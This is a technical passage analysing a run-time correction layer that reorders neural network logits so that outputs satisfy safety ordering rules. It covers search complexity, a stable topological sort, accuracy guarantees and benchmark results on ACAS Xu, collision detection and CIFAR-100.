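That result is partly luck, because it depends on the order in which the engineers wrote Q1. If they had written the equivalent "y0 < y2 or y0 < y1", a search that follows the written order would have returned "y0 < y2 and y3 < y2". This conjunction still allows class 1 to come first, but it excludes the safe ranking 1, 0, 2, 3, which differs from the network's own ranking only in the last two places.

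The loss can be larger when the current top class must be replaced. Suppose an ACAS Xu network outputs [900, 100, 300, 140, 500] in a head-on encounter. Clear of conflict (class 0) ranks first, strong right (class 4) second, and weak left (class 1) last. Swapping the top two would satisfy the rule and reverse the order of only one pair of classes. However, all four alternatives put some class above class 0, so the search moves none of them to the front and returns y0 < y1 only because the formula lists it first. Putting weak left above clear of conflict reverses the order of at least four pairs.

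The search can even return a conjunction that a safe output violates. If the logits are [500, 100, 300, 140, 900], strong right already has the highest logit and the head-on rule holds. Class 4 is a root in all four alternatives, so the search again returns y0 < y1, which is false for this output. It therefore makes sense to check the rules first and search only if the output breaks one.

If the property is itself a conjunction, there is only one alternative, so nothing is lost. Local robustness and the CIFAR-100 rules are conjunctions.

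### Choosing the closest output instead

Pal and Li's layer also collects the active rules and expands them into DNF, but it considers all the alternatives together and picks the safe output closest to the network's own. It measures closeness by the sum of the absolute changes in the outputs. Its rules can use any linear inequalities, including margins and limits on individual values as well as orderings.

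Pal and Li illustrate the method with a single output whose safe values run from 0 to 3 and from 7 to 10. If the network outputs 4.5, the closest safe value is 3, at a distance of 1.5. Linear programming, the standard tool for such problems, can't directly handle a safe set with a gap, so they fill the gap by allowing weighted averages of safe points. They pair each safe value with its distance from the prediction before averaging, so that the distances are averaged too. Without this pairing, 4.5 would count as safe, because it is a weighted average of 3 and 7. An average of several distances is never smaller than the smallest of them, so the minimum is at a genuine safe point, provided the solver returns a corner of the enlarged region.

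For y = [7, 9, 2, 4], satisfying "y0 < y1 and y3 < y2" requires a total change of just over 2, compared with just over 5 for "y0 < y2 and y3 < y2" and just over 7 for "y0 < y2 and y1 < y0". The closest-output method therefore chooses the same alternative as FindSatConstraint, but its choice doesn't depend on how the engineers ordered the rules. The method uses non-strict inequalities, so without a small added margin it would return y2 = y3, which violates y3 < y2.

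The closest output that satisfies the property may have a different prediction. For example, given the logits [10, 9, 0] and the rule "y0 < y1 or y1 < y2", the smallest correction changes the top class by putting class 1 above class 0, with a total change of just over 1. FindSatConstraint instead selects y1 < y2, which lets class 0 stay on top but moves class 2 from last place to second. This is the better choice if the system uses only the prediction. If the system then averages the scores, as ACAS Xu does, there is a good case for changing them as little as possible.

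Finding the closest output also takes longer. In a test with three outputs and seven rules for controlling a cooling system, Pal and Li's layer took about 29 milliseconds per input and satisfied the rules every time. The network alone took less than a microsecond. A faster version of the layer, which fills the gaps for each rule separately instead of expanding to DNF, took 25 milliseconds but did not always satisfy the rules.

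In *Beyond the convexity assumption*, Stoian and Giunchiglia (2025) enforce similar rules on networks that generate synthetic tabular data. Their layer adjusts the outputs one at a time, moving each to its nearest permitted value. This avoids committing to an alternative in advance, but Pal and Li point out that the result is optimal only for the fixed order in which the layer adjusts the outputs.

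### Avoiding the expansion

Some formulas can be solved without listing every alternative. *Solving Partial Order Constraints for LPO Termination*, which deals with order constraints from proofs that computations terminate, builds one graph with an edge for every literal in the unexpanded formula. Literals can contradict one another only if they lie on a cycle, so each group of classes linked by cycles can be handled separately.

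For Q1 and Q2, the edges are 1→0, 2→0, 0→1 and 2→3, and the only cycle is between classes 0 and 1. The literals y0 < y2 and y3 < y2 are not on that cycle, so they can't be part of any contradiction. Making both true satisfies Q1 and Q2, which proves that a solution exists without expanding anything. However, this shortcut doesn't take into account which alternative best preserves the network's ranking, and here it gives the one that excludes the ranking 1, 0, 2, 3.

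*Variations on an Ordering Theme with Constraints*, by Guttmann and Maucher, extends topological sorting to rules of the form "c < a or c < b", which require c to come below at least one of a and b. The algorithm builds the ranking from the top down. At each step it picks an element that no remaining rule requires to be below another, places it next, and removes the rules that this satisfies. If there is no such element, no valid ranking exists. With suitable data structures, the running time is linear in the size of the input. Q1 has the required form, and so does the head-on rule, but with four options instead of two. Q2 does not, because one of its literals puts class 1 lower and the other puts class 3 lower.

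## How hard the ordering problem is

Testing a single conjunction of ordering literals takes very little computation, even with many classes. Rules that contain "or" can be much harder. In general they make the search NP-complete, so every known method takes impractically long on some large cases. The ACAS Xu rules are far too small for this to matter, but it may matter for larger sets of rules. The search method that Leino and colleagues use also adds some running time that a different method would avoid.

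### One conjunction

A program can test a conjunction by removing roots from the order graph one at a time. It keeps a count of the edges that point into each remaining class, and a class is a root when its count is zero. If the program can remove every class, the conjunction is satisfiable.

The program handles each class and each literal at most once, so the work is proportional to the number of classes plus the number of literals. The CIFAR-100 rule has 100 classes and 475 literals, which makes 575 small steps. The program can reduce this further by adding an extra node to the graph, with the five classes in a group above it and the other 95 below it. This takes 100 edges instead of the 475 needed to compare each of the five classes with each of the other 95, and it permits exactly the same rankings.

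### Where "or" makes it hard

A problem belongs to the class NP if a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, which means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The ordering problem is in NP because a program can check a ranking by evaluating every rule on it. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a polynomial-time method for any one of them would yield one for every problem in the class. Nobody knows of such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

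In the betweenness problem, a standard example, the input is a set of items and a list of triples (a, b, c). The task is to find a ranking that puts b between a and c for every triple, where either a or c may come first. Opatrny proved in 1979 that this problem is NP-complete. According to *Total ordering problem*, AcaWiki's summary of the proof, Opatrny started from another hard problem, colouring items with two colours so that no listed group of up to three items is all one colour.

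Any betweenness problem can be rewritten as a set of safe-ordering constraints. Each item becomes a class, and each triple becomes a constraint that applies to every input. Writing a, b and c for the logits of the three classes, the postcondition is

(a < b or c < b) and (b < a or b < c).

The first bracket holds when b is not the smallest of the three, and the second holds when b is not the largest. The translation needs only four literals per triple, so a search that handled all safe-ordering constraints in polynomial time would also solve betweenness in polynomial time.

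Each bracket is easy by itself, and only the combination is hard. If every rule looks like the second bracket, the linear-time algorithm of Guttmann and Maucher solves the problem by building the ranking from the top down. If every rule looks like the first, the same algorithm works from the bottom up. The ACAS Xu rules include both types. Property 3 requires clear of conflict to rank below at least one other advisory, and property 2 requires it to rank above at least one. These two properties never apply together, since property 3 covers intruders within 1,800 feet and property 2 covers those more than 55,000 feet away.

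Guttmann and Maucher also worked out which other rules about triples are hard. Three items can appear in six orders, and a rule permits some of these and forbids the rest, which gives 64 possible kinds of rule. Many are the same rule with the items renamed or the ranking reversed. Of the 13 that remain, six are solvable in polynomial time and seven are NP-complete. Here are five of them:

| Rule for every listed triple | As literals | Difficulty |
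|---|---|---|
| c is below both a and b | c < a and c < b | Polynomial |
| c is below at least one of a and b | c < a or c < b | Polynomial |
| b is between a and c | (a < b or c < b) and (b < a or b < c) | NP-complete |
| b is not between a and c | (a < b and c < b) or (b < a and b < c) | NP-complete |
| The order is not a < b < c | b < a or c < b | NP-complete |

The last rule forbids only one of the six orders and has two literals, like the easy rule "c < a or c < b". The easy rule has c on the lower side of both literals, while the last rule, which is hard, has b on the lower side of one and the higher side of the other. The hard kinds stay hard even if no class appears in more than one triple, as long as single literals can link the triples.

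Bodirsky and Kára extended the classification to rules about any number of items, including rules that allow ties. According to *Algebraic and algorithmic synergies between promise and infinite-domain CSPs* (Mottet, 2025), they showed that for any fixed choice of permitted rules, the problem is either solvable in polynomial time or NP-complete. Their polynomial-time algorithms work only when the rules are of a tractable kind. Mottet's new algorithms run in polynomial time on any set of ordering rules. If they reject a set, no ranking satisfies it, but their acceptance guarantees that a ranking exists only when the rules are of a kind that isn't NP-hard. Engineers could therefore use such an algorithm to look for contradictions in their rules, though it might miss some for the harder kinds.

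### Few classes or many

NP-completeness describes how the work grows as the number of classes increases. With five classes there are 120 rankings, so a program can try them all, however complicated the rules are. With ten there are 3.6 million, which a program can still check offline, but with 20 there are about 2.4 × 10^18.

Kim and Gonçalves (2012), in *On Exact Algorithms for Permutation CSP*, study how much an exact method can improve on this. In their problem, each constraint gives an order for some of the items, and the goal is to find a ranking that satisfies as many constraints as possible. Betweenness fits this form if each triple becomes two constraints, a–b–c and c–b–a. No ranking can satisfy both, so a ranking solves the betweenness problem exactly when it satisfies one constraint from every triple.

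When each constraint involves at most three items, a method similar to the Held–Karp algorithm for the travelling salesman problem takes time roughly proportional to 2^m for m classes. It builds the ranking one class at a time and records which classes it has placed, but not their order. For 20 classes, it considers about a million sets instead of 2.4 × 10^18 rankings. Kim and Gonçalves proved that with four items per constraint, no method is much faster than listing every ranking, unless the exponential time hypothesis is false. This hypothesis is the widely held assumption that solving Boolean formulas takes exponential time in the worst case. For 100 classes, even 2^m is about 10^30, so an exact method has to exploit the structure of the particular constraints.

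### How the alternatives multiply

FindSatConstraint expands the active rules into DNF and tests the resulting alternatives rather than trying rankings. The number of alternatives is the product of the number of options in each rule. Four rules with four options each give up to 4^4 = 256 alternatives. Twenty such rules give up to 4^20, or about 1.1 trillion, and testing them all at a microsecond each would take almost 13 days.

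This can be far more work than the problem requires. A classifier with eight classes has only 40,320 possible rankings, so trying them all means testing 27 million times fewer candidates than the trillion alternatives.

The search may still finish quickly, because it stops at the first alternative that works. Leino and colleagues generate the alternatives one at a time, which also saves memory. To keep the current prediction where possible, their program can go through the alternatives twice. The first pass skips every alternative that puts another class above the current top class, and the second pass tests the skipped ones. If the rules force the top class to change, the first pass goes through all trillion alternatives without testing any for cycles.

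The program could easily avoid this by discarding any option that prevents the top class from ranking first before it combines the rules. This works because an alternative combines one option from each rule, and it leaves the top class free to rank first only if all of those options do. The program would then check 80 options instead of a trillion combinations, and it could end the first pass immediately if a rule had no options left. Discarding options doesn't help when the rules contradict each other, because a search through the DNF must then find a cycle in every alternative.

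### What the published bound counts

Leino and colleagues give the worst-case cost of their correction layer as

O(log m × p1 × p2 × ... × pr + m log m),

where m is the number of classes, r is the number of rules and pi is the number of alternatives in rule i. The product is the largest possible number of alternatives, log m is the cost of testing one of them for cycles, and m log m is the cost of the final sort.

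The formula assumes that each postcondition is already in DNF. Converting a single rule that joins 20 two-way choices with "and" gives a pi of about a million, so even a few rules can require a long search.

The formula also counts each matrix multiplication as one step. This is a reasonable model for small matrices on a graphics processor, which does thousands of calculations at once. But if each arithmetic operation counts as a step, the standard way to multiply two m × m matrices takes about m³ steps, and the cycle test needs about log m of these multiplications. The table compares the cycle test with the graph search for one conjunction. The search figures are for the largest possible acyclic graph, which has an edge between every pair of classes.

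| Classes | Matrix memory (4 bytes per entry) | Multiplications | Steps with matrices | Steps with graph search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 KB | 7 | 7 million | 5,050 |
| 1,000 | 4 MB | 10 | 10 billion | 500,500 |
| 128,000 | 66 GB | 17 | 3.6 × 10^16 | 8.2 billion |

The last row applies to language models, which are classifiers that choose the next word or word fragment from a vocabulary that can have about 128,000 entries. A matrix for that many classes would not fit in the 24 GB of memory on the graphics card that Leino and colleagues used. At 10^14 steps per second, testing one alternative would take about six minutes.

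These limits come from the matrix implementation, not from the ordering problem. A program that stores only the edges uses memory in proportion to the number of classes and literals. Even a program that uses matrices can leave out classes that no literal mentions. A conjunction of 1,000 literals mentions at most 2,000 classes, so its matrix needs only 16 MB. The product of the pi comes from expanding the rules into DNF, so another search method can avoid it. NP-completeness does come from the ordering problem, so it applies to any method that handles all ordering rules.

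### The scaling experiment

Leino and colleagues measured how running time grows in practice, using randomly generated rules. Their standard setup had ten inputs, eight classes, four rules with four alternatives each, and a network with six hidden layers of 1,000 neurons. The correction layer added about a quarter of a millisecond per input, roughly a tenfold increase in prediction time. They varied the number of rules, alternatives, classes and hidden layers one at a time, averaging over five trials.

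Only the number of classes clearly affected the added time. Making the network deeper had no effect, as expected, since the layer uses only the input and the logits. More surprisingly, adding rules or alternatives also had little effect. Leino and colleagues conclude that the search usually finds a satisfiable alternative early and that sorting the classes takes most of the time. They acknowledge that the general problem is NP-complete, but think the results suggest that hard cases will be rare in practice.

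This conclusion is weaker than it looks because of how the rules were generated. Each precondition is a box that covers 0.4 of the range of each input, and any two boxes overlap with a probability of about 30%, which matches independent placement along each of the ten inputs. But boxes placed this way mostly overlap only at their edges, and a random point in one box has only about a 0.14% chance of lying in a given other box. Even with 20 rules, fewer than 3% of the points sampled from the boxes would activate a second rule. Half of the generated data activates no rule.

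The search therefore almost never had to combine rules. When only one rule was active, the search returned the first alternative it tested, because the generator redraws any alternative that contains a cycle and so every alternative is satisfiable. Even two active rules would usually be compatible, since alternatives average only three of the 56 possible literals. The experiment provides good evidence about the effect of classes and network depth, but little evidence about cases where many rules apply at once.

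A harder test would make every rule apply to every input and add rules until they almost contradict each other. Goerdt notes in *On Random Betweenness Constraints* that some types of random ordering constraints have a sharp threshold in the number of constraints, below which nearly every random set is satisfiable and above which nearly every set is unsatisfiable. Random Boolean formulas have a similar threshold, and the hardest formulas tend to be near it.

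### Learning from contradictions

An SMT solver can search for a safe ordering without listing the alternatives. Its SAT solver chooses literals that satisfy the rules, and its theory solver checks them for cycles. If there is a cycle, the theory solver returns the literals that form it, and the SAT solver adds a rule that at least one of them must be false.

The worked example has two rules, "y0 < y1 or y0 < y2" and "y1 < y0 or y3 < y2". If the solver first chooses y0 < y1 and y1 < y0, these form a cycle, so it records that they can't both be true. If it then keeps y0 < y1, the second rule forces y3 < y2, and these two inequalities together are a solution.

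The benefit grows with the number of rules. Suppose there are 20 rules with four options each, and the same two literals are options in two of them. The pair then appears in 4^18, or about 69 billion, of the trillion alternatives, and the learned rule excludes them all at once. A search through the DNF could find the same cycle in each one. The SMT solver still takes exponential time in the worst case, but it can often prove a set of rules contradictory after finding only a few cycles.

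Leino and colleagues considered using Z3, a widely used SMT solver, but wrote their own matrix-based search for two reasons. First, they found that calls to an SMT solver significantly limit how efficiently a program can use graphics processors. This speed argument is strong when a layer has less than a millisecond to correct an output and only a few rules to satisfy, although they publish no timings for Z3. Second, their search runs inside TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, so a training algorithm can compute gradients through it.

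The second reason is that the correction should preserve as much of the network's ranking as possible, but an ordinary SMT solver returns any solution that satisfies the rules. Expressing a preference requires Max-SMT, an extension in which some constraints are mandatory and the solver satisfies as many of the others as it can. The active rules would be mandatory, and each pair of classes would have an optional constraint that the pair stay in its original order. That makes 10 optional constraints for ACAS Xu and 4,950 for CIFAR-100.

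This second reason is less convincing. Two ordinary queries are enough to keep the top class without Max-SMT. The first query adds the requirement that the current top class outrank every other class, and if that is unsatisfiable, the second query drops the requirement. Max-SMT is necessary only for finding the ranking that reverses the fewest pairs. The matrix-based search doesn't guarantee that ranking, because it commits to the first satisfiable alternative.

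## Reordering the logits to satisfy the conjunction

FindSatConstraint only chooses a way to satisfy the rules, so the network's output still has to change. Leino and colleagues make the change in a self-correcting layer, which they add after the network's last layer. It takes the input x and the logits y, and works as follows:

1. Check whether y satisfies the active postcondition. If it does, return y unchanged.
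2. Otherwise, run FindSatConstraint. If there is no solution, abstain by returning a special symbol, ⊥, instead of logits.
3. If the search returns a conjunction q, sort the classes into an order that respects q. Give the largest of the original logits to the first class, the second largest to the second class, and so on.

Without step 1, the layer could alter a safe output, because the search sometimes returns a conjunction that a safe output violates.

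The corrected output contains the same m numbers as the original, assigned to different classes. If q is satisfiable, reordering the logits is always enough to satisfy it. Its order graph has a topological order, and assigning any m distinct numbers in that order, from largest to smallest, makes every literal in q true. The network's own logits are m distinct numbers, so they work even if they differ only in the sixth decimal place.

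### The stable topological sort

An order graph can have many topological orders, and some change the network's ranking much more than others. In the example from the search, the logits are y = [7, 9, 2, 4] and q is "y0 < y1 and y3 < y2". Classes 1 and 2 are both roots, so an ordinary topological sort might return the order 2, 1, 0, 3. The corrected logits would then be [4, 7, 9, 2], which satisfy q but change the prediction from class 1 to class 2 even though q doesn't require it.

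Leino and colleagues therefore modified a parallel sorting algorithm from 1981 to take the original logits into account. Call class i an ancestor of class j if a path of edges leads from i to j, which means that q forces i to rank above j. The modified sort computes two numbers for each class:

- the adjusted value, which is the smallest logit among the class itself and its ancestors
- the depth, which is the number of edges in the longest path that ends at the class

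It then sorts the classes by adjusted value, largest first. If two classes tie, the one with the smaller depth goes first.

| Class | Logit | Ancestors | Adjusted value | Depth | New logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| 1 | 9 | none | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | none | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Class 3 has to rank below class 2, so its adjusted value drops from 4 to 2. The two classes then tie, and class 2 goes first because it is a root. The new order is 1, 0, 2, 3, which swaps only classes 2 and 3, and the corrected output is [7, 9, 4, 2].

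The sort always respects q. For any edge from i to j, class i and all of its ancestors are ancestors of j, so j's adjusted value can't be larger than i's. If j's value is smaller, j comes after i in the order. If the values are equal, j still comes after i because it is deeper, since the longest path to i can continue along the edge to j.

The sort is "stable" in the sense that it changes nothing when the logits already satisfy q. In that case, every ancestor of a class has a larger logit than the class itself, so the adjusted values equal the original logits. Classes that tie on both adjusted value and depth have no path between them, so either order is safe. Using the original logits as a final tie-break preserves the network's ranking of these classes.

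### How much the correction changes

The layer does not always find the smallest correction. Property 2 for ACAS Xu requires that clear of conflict (class 0) not come last, and the output [100, 900, 300, 140, 500] violates it. Each of the four ways to satisfy the property leads to a different correction:

| Literal chosen | Corrected logits | New ranking | Pairs reversed | Total change in logits |
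|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 < y0 | [140, 100, 500, 300, 900] | 4, 2, 3, 0, 1 | 4 | 1,600 |
| y2 < y0 | [140, 900, 100, 300, 500] | 1, 4, 3, 0, 2 | 2 | 400 |
| y3 < y0 | [140, 900, 300, 100, 500] | 1, 4, 2, 0, 3 | 1 | 80 |
| y4 < y0 | [140, 900, 500, 300, 100] | 1, 2, 3, 0, 4 | 3 | 800 |

The search moves y1 < y0 to the back of the list because satisfying it would replace the top class, weak left. Of the other three constraints, y3 < y0 would change the ranking least, since it only swaps the last two classes. But the search returns y2 < y0 because the formula lists it first of the three, and this drops weak right (class 2) from third place to last.

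For a short rule like this one, a program could run the sort for every alternative that keeps the top class and choose the result that reverses the fewest pairs. This would find the best correction here, but not in general, because the stable sort can reverse more pairs than necessary even once q is fixed. When a class ranks too high, the sort always moves it down, even if moving another class up would reverse fewer pairs. For the logits [900, 500, 300, 140, 100] and the conjunction "y1 < y4 and y2 < y4", the sort moves classes 1 and 2 below class 4 and returns the ranking 0, 3, 4, 1, 2, which reverses four pairs. Moving class 4 up to second place gives 0, 4, 1, 2, 3 and reverses only three.

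The difference grows with the number of classes. Suppose a classifier has 100 classes and the class in last place has to outrank the 49 classes in places 2 to 50. The sort moves all 49 to the bottom and reverses 2,450 pairs, while moving the last class up to second place would reverse 98.

No fast method is likely to always find the best ranking. *Comparing and Aggregating Partial Orders with Kendall Tau Distances* (Brandenburg, Gleißner and Hofmeier, 2011) shows that, given a full ranking, a set of required comparisons and a number k, it is NP-complete to decide whether some ranking meets the requirements and reverses at most k pairs. With five classes, a program can check all 120 rankings.

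Brandenburg and colleagues also give a polynomial-time method that never reverses more than twice the minimum number of pairs. It first solves a linear program with two variables for each pair of classes, which indicate how strongly the solution favours each order. It then builds the ranking much as quicksort does, repeatedly choosing a class and dividing the others into those above and below it. With 100 classes, the linear program has 9,900 variables and hundreds of thousands of constraints, which is a lot of computation for a layer that must run on every unsafe output.

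### When the top class has to change

In the head-on encounter from the previous sections, the network outputs [900, 100, 300, 140, 500], which ranks clear of conflict first. The search returns y0 < y1, which requires weak left to rank above clear of conflict. The sort moves clear of conflict from first place to last, and the corrected logits are [100, 140, 500, 300, 900]. The new prediction is strong right, which originally ranked second, even though the literal involves weak left.

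Strong right also now has the score of 900 that the network computed for clear of conflict. Software that treats the size of the top score as a measure of confidence will therefore assign very high confidence to strong right for no good reason. The reordering changes the logits by a total of 1,600, although a change of just over 400 would have been enough to put strong right first. This matters for ACAS Xu because it averages the scores over several possible states of the encounter.

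Other correction layers calculate new values. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) describes one for rules that restrict which class may rank first. The layer selects the permitted class with the highest original probability, then quickly approximates the closest output in which that class ranks first. In the paper's example, the network gives three classes the probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and only the first class is permitted. The layer averages the first two probabilities, adds a margin of 0.01 between them, and returns 0.405, 0.395 and 0.2. Rearranging would return 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which hides the fact that the network gave a different class the highest probability. However, a rule about the top class alone can't express property 2 or the CIFAR-100 rule, which restrict lower places in the ranking.

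### Safety and abstention

Leino and colleagues prove that the layer is safe and abstains only when it has to. It returns an output that satisfies all the constraints at x if one exists, and ⊥ otherwise.

The proof follows the three steps. An output that passes the check in step 1 is already safe. Otherwise, the result follows from the soundness and completeness of the search, because the sort always produces an output that satisfies q. The proof does not depend on the network's weights, architecture or training, so the guarantee applies even to a network with random weights.

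When the layer returns ⊥, it doesn't specify what the rest of the system should do. An aircraft still needs an advisory, so its designers have to provide a fallback, such as a simpler controller or an alert to the operator. If the layer instead returned the network's prediction unchanged, it would always produce an answer, but other software couldn't distinguish that answer from a safe one unless the layer also reported the conflict. If engineers can prove in advance that their constraints never conflict, the layer will never abstain.

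### Transparency and accuracy

The layer is also transparent, meaning that if some safe output at x has the same top class as the network's output, the corrected output keeps that top class.

If the original output is safe, the layer doesn't change it, so suppose it is unsafe and let c be its top class. As shown earlier, if a safe output with c on top exists, the search returns a conjunction in which c is a root. A root has no ancestors, so c's adjusted value is its own logit, which is the largest. Every other class has an adjusted value no larger than its own logit, which is smaller than c's, so the sort puts c first.

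Transparency leads to a theorem about accuracy. Write F(x) for the network's prediction, F\*(x) for the correct class, and G(x) for the prediction after correction. Assume that the correct class is always allowed, meaning that for every x, some output satisfies the constraints and has F\*(x) on top. Then

if F(x) = F\*(x), then G(x) = F\*(x).

The corrected network is at least as accurate as the original on any set of inputs. If the original network's prediction is correct, then by assumption some safe output has the same top class, so the layer keeps that class, by transparency. The corrected network can be more accurate because the layer sometimes replaces a wrong prediction with the right one.

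The assumption is reasonable if "correct" means what an ideal expert would choose, because a sensible rule should not forbid the right answer, but it is less secure if "correct" means the label in a data set. ACAS Xu networks learn from a table that violates some of the usual safety properties. Wherever the table's best advisory breaks a rule, the layer overrides even a network that reproduces the table perfectly, which lowers accuracy measured against the table. Whether this makes the aircraft safer depends on whether the rule or the table is right at that point.

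The theorem also covers only the top class, so the correction can still lower top-five accuracy, a common measure for image classifiers that counts a prediction as correct if the right class is among the first five. Suppose a network ranks a wrong class first and the right one second, and the two belong to different CIFAR-100 groups. The rule requires the five classes in the wrong class's group to fill the top five places, so the correction moves the right class to sixth or lower. Top-one accuracy doesn't change, but the prediction no longer counts as correct under top-five accuracy.

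### The longest-path matrix

The sort needs the ancestors and the depth of every class. A single m × m matrix P can provide both, where Pij is the length of the longest path from class i to class j, or −∞ if there is no path. For an acyclic graph, the diagonal entries are 0.

To compute P, Leino and colleagues start with a matrix that has 0 on the diagonal, 1 for each edge and −∞ everywhere else. They then square it repeatedly, using a modified multiplication that replaces products with sums and sums with maximums:

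new Pij = the maximum over all k of (Pik + Pkj).

Here k is a class that a path from i to j may pass through. For example, the conjunction "y1 < y0 and y2 < y1 and y2 < y0" has edges 0→1, 1→2 and 0→2. P02 starts at 1 because of the direct edge. Squaring the matrix raises it to 2, because the path through class 1 is longer, with length 1 + 1. Each squaring doubles the length of the paths the matrix covers.

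In column j of the finished matrix, the entries that are 0 or more mark class j and its ancestors, so the adjusted value of class j is the smallest logit among them. The largest entry in the column is the depth of class j, which is the only other value the sort uses. A cycle gives a path of positive length from a class back to itself, which appears as a positive entry on the diagonal of the same matrix, so the cycle test and the sort can share most of their computation.

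A graphics processor can compute the entries of each new matrix in parallel. P depends on q but not on the logits, so engineers with a short list of possible conjunctions could also compute the matrices in advance. The CIFAR-100 rules need only 20 matrices, one for each group. At run time, the layer would then only need to compute the adjusted values and do the final sort.

### Training through the layer

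Training adjusts a network's weights using derivatives, which measure how a small change in each weight affects the error. If the network includes the self-correcting layer, the training algorithm must also calculate derivatives through that layer. It can do so because the layer only rearranges the logits. As long as a small change in the logits does not alter the arrangement, each corrected logit changes by exactly as much as the original logit it came from. In the running example, raising the network's y3 from 4 to 4.1 changes the corrected output from [7, 9, 4, 2] to [7, 9, 4.1, 2].

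The self-correcting layer is not differentiable everywhere, because its output can jump where the arrangement changes. *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking* (Blondel, Teboul and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes sorted values from ranks. The sorted values change smoothly except at occasional kinks, whereas a class's rank stays constant and then jumps, so its derivative is either zero or undefined. The layer passes on derivatives of the values but not of the choice of arrangement, so training gets no direct signal about how to change the logits so that the output would not need correcting.

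Leino and colleagues trained networks with the layer in place but found no clear gain. One possible reason is that the derivatives can go to the wrong class. Suppose strong right is the correct advisory in the head-on example. Its corrected logit is 900, which came from the network's logit for clear of conflict. To raise the corrected logit for strong right, training would raise the network's logit for clear of conflict, the advisory that the rule forbids. The corrected prediction is also already right by a wide margin, so the measured error is close to zero and the weights hardly change.

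Konathala and colleagues analyse a related problem in their own layer. In their example, the layer averages the first two probabilities, so the output has the same derivative with respect to each, and training gets no information about which of the two classes should have scored higher. In general, their layer blocks one direction of the training signal for every class that it has to move below the chosen one.

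To fix this, they add a penalty to the training error, proportional to the squared distance between the outputs before and after correction. They prove that the derivatives of this penalty lie entirely in the blocked directions. In the example, the penalty pushes the first probability up from 0.3 and the second down from 0.5, so the network gradually learns to satisfy the rule without correction. The same penalty could be useful with the self-correcting layer. For y = [7, 9, 2, 4], it would pull y2 and y3 towards each other, which reduces the violation of y3 < y2.

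Training through a correction layer may also be more useful when data are scarce. Pal and Li, who train their networks and correction layer together, report that the rules are a strong guide to learning in that case. The rules probably add less for a network that learns from millions of table entries, as in ACAS Xu.

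## What run-time correction achieved in tests and what it leaves open

Leino and colleagues tested the self-correcting layer on the ACAS Xu networks, a network that predicts vehicle collisions, and two image classifiers. In all three tests, the corrected networks obeyed every rule and kept their accuracy, and the layer added less than a millisecond per input. The proofs already imply that the rules hold, so the tests mainly provide evidence about accuracy and speed. The evidence about speed is good, but the test data did little to test how the layer affects accuracy.

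### ACAS Xu

Leino and colleagues enforced the nine ACAS Xu properties that are orderings. Each of the 45 networks has to satisfy only the properties that apply to it. Nine already did, and the other 36 violated at least one. They compared their method with ART, a 2020 method by Lin and colleagues that trains networks with a penalty for unsafe behaviour.

| Networks | Method | Safe networks | Mean accuracy |
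|---|---|---|---|
| 36 unsafe | Original | 0 | 100% |
| 36 unsafe | ART | 36 | 94.4% |
| 36 unsafe | Self-correcting layer | 36 | 100% |
| 9 safe | Original | 9 | 100% |
| 9 safe | ART | 9 | 94.3% |
| 9 safe | Self-correcting layer | 9 | 100% |

Leino and colleagues measured accuracy on a synthetic test set from Lin and colleagues, with 5,000 random points for each network, because the original training data are not public. The "correct" label for each point is the original network's prediction. The original networks therefore score 100% by definition, and a corrected network scores 100% only if the layer never changes a prediction.

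Some rules can conflict with these labels. Property 8, for example, requires "clear of conflict" or "weak left" to be the top class. If a network breaks this rule, the layer must change the prediction, which then counts as an error. Leino and colleagues report that no test point violated such a rule, although violations exist elsewhere in the input space.

Eight of the nine properties work this way because they restrict only the top class. The exception is property 2, which requires that "clear of conflict" not come last. So on all 225,000 test points, the layer can at most have moved "clear of conflict" out of last place, and a layer that did nothing would also have scored 100%.

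Random test points rarely fall where the rules matter most. Property 3, the rule for head-on encounters, applies only when the intruder is within 0.06 radians of straight ahead and its relative heading is at least 3.10 radians. If the test points cover the input space evenly, only about one in 7,900 meets both conditions. The distance must also fall within a 300-foot band of a range that spans more than 55,000 feet. Fewer than one point in a million meets all three conditions, so the test set probably contains no such encounter.

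The comparison with ART has a similar weakness, because accuracy on these labels measures similarity to the original networks, not the quality of the advice. Boniol and colleagues' comparison showed that some of these networks often disagree with the lookup table where it calls for a turn. A retrained network that fixed some of those errors would lose accuracy in this test. The gap of nearly six percentage points therefore shows that ART changed the networks' predictions more, but not that the retrained networks give worse advice.

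The layer added 0.26 milliseconds per input, which made prediction up to eight times slower. Leino and colleagues measured this on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, which an aircraft would not normally carry. But correcting five logits takes so little arithmetic that an ordinary processor should be able to do it easily.

### Collision Detection

The second benchmark uses the 500 robustness rules for vehicle collisions, each of which extends the network's prediction at one input to a small box around that input. The original network satisfied 328 of these rules and had 99.9% accuracy. ART satisfied 481, but its accuracy fell to 96.8%. The corrected network satisfied all 500 and kept the original accuracy of 99.9%. The layer added about half a millisecond, making prediction less than three times slower.

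Again, accuracy did not change because no test point violated a rule. Using the layer for robustness also has a deeper problem. People usually test robustness at a sample of inputs to estimate how a network behaves at similar inputs. The original network was robust at about 66% of the 500 points, which suggests a similar rate at comparable new points. The corrected network is robust at all 500, but this result can't be used to estimate its robustness at new points, because the network is unchanged outside the 500 boxes.

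The layer works like a list of exceptions. When an input falls in a listed box and the network's prediction differs from its prediction at the box's centre, the layer swaps the two logits. If the prediction at the centre is wrong, this spreads the error to the rest of the box. If the network's prediction used to change inside the box, it may now change at the edge instead, so inputs near the edge are still not robust.

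ART's training also used these 500 rules, so its 96% may overstate its robustness elsewhere. But unlike the layer, ART can also affect the network's behaviour at new points, because it changes the network's weights.

### CIFAR-100

Leino and colleagues required the image classifiers to rank the five classes in the predicted class's group as the top five. They tested a small convolutional network with about 1 million parameters and a ResNet-50, a standard image network, with about 24 million. Before correction, the outputs violated this rule on about 98% of inputs. The layer removed all the violations without lowering accuracy.

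Correction was certain to leave accuracy unchanged. The rule applies to whichever group the network predicts, so the predicted class can always stay on top, and the transparency proof guarantees that it does.

The timing results are more informative, because the layer had to reorder almost every output. It added 0.77 milliseconds per image for the small network and 0.82 for the ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 has 24 times as many parameters, but its overhead was only about 6% higher, which supports the claim that the overhead doesn't depend on the network's size.

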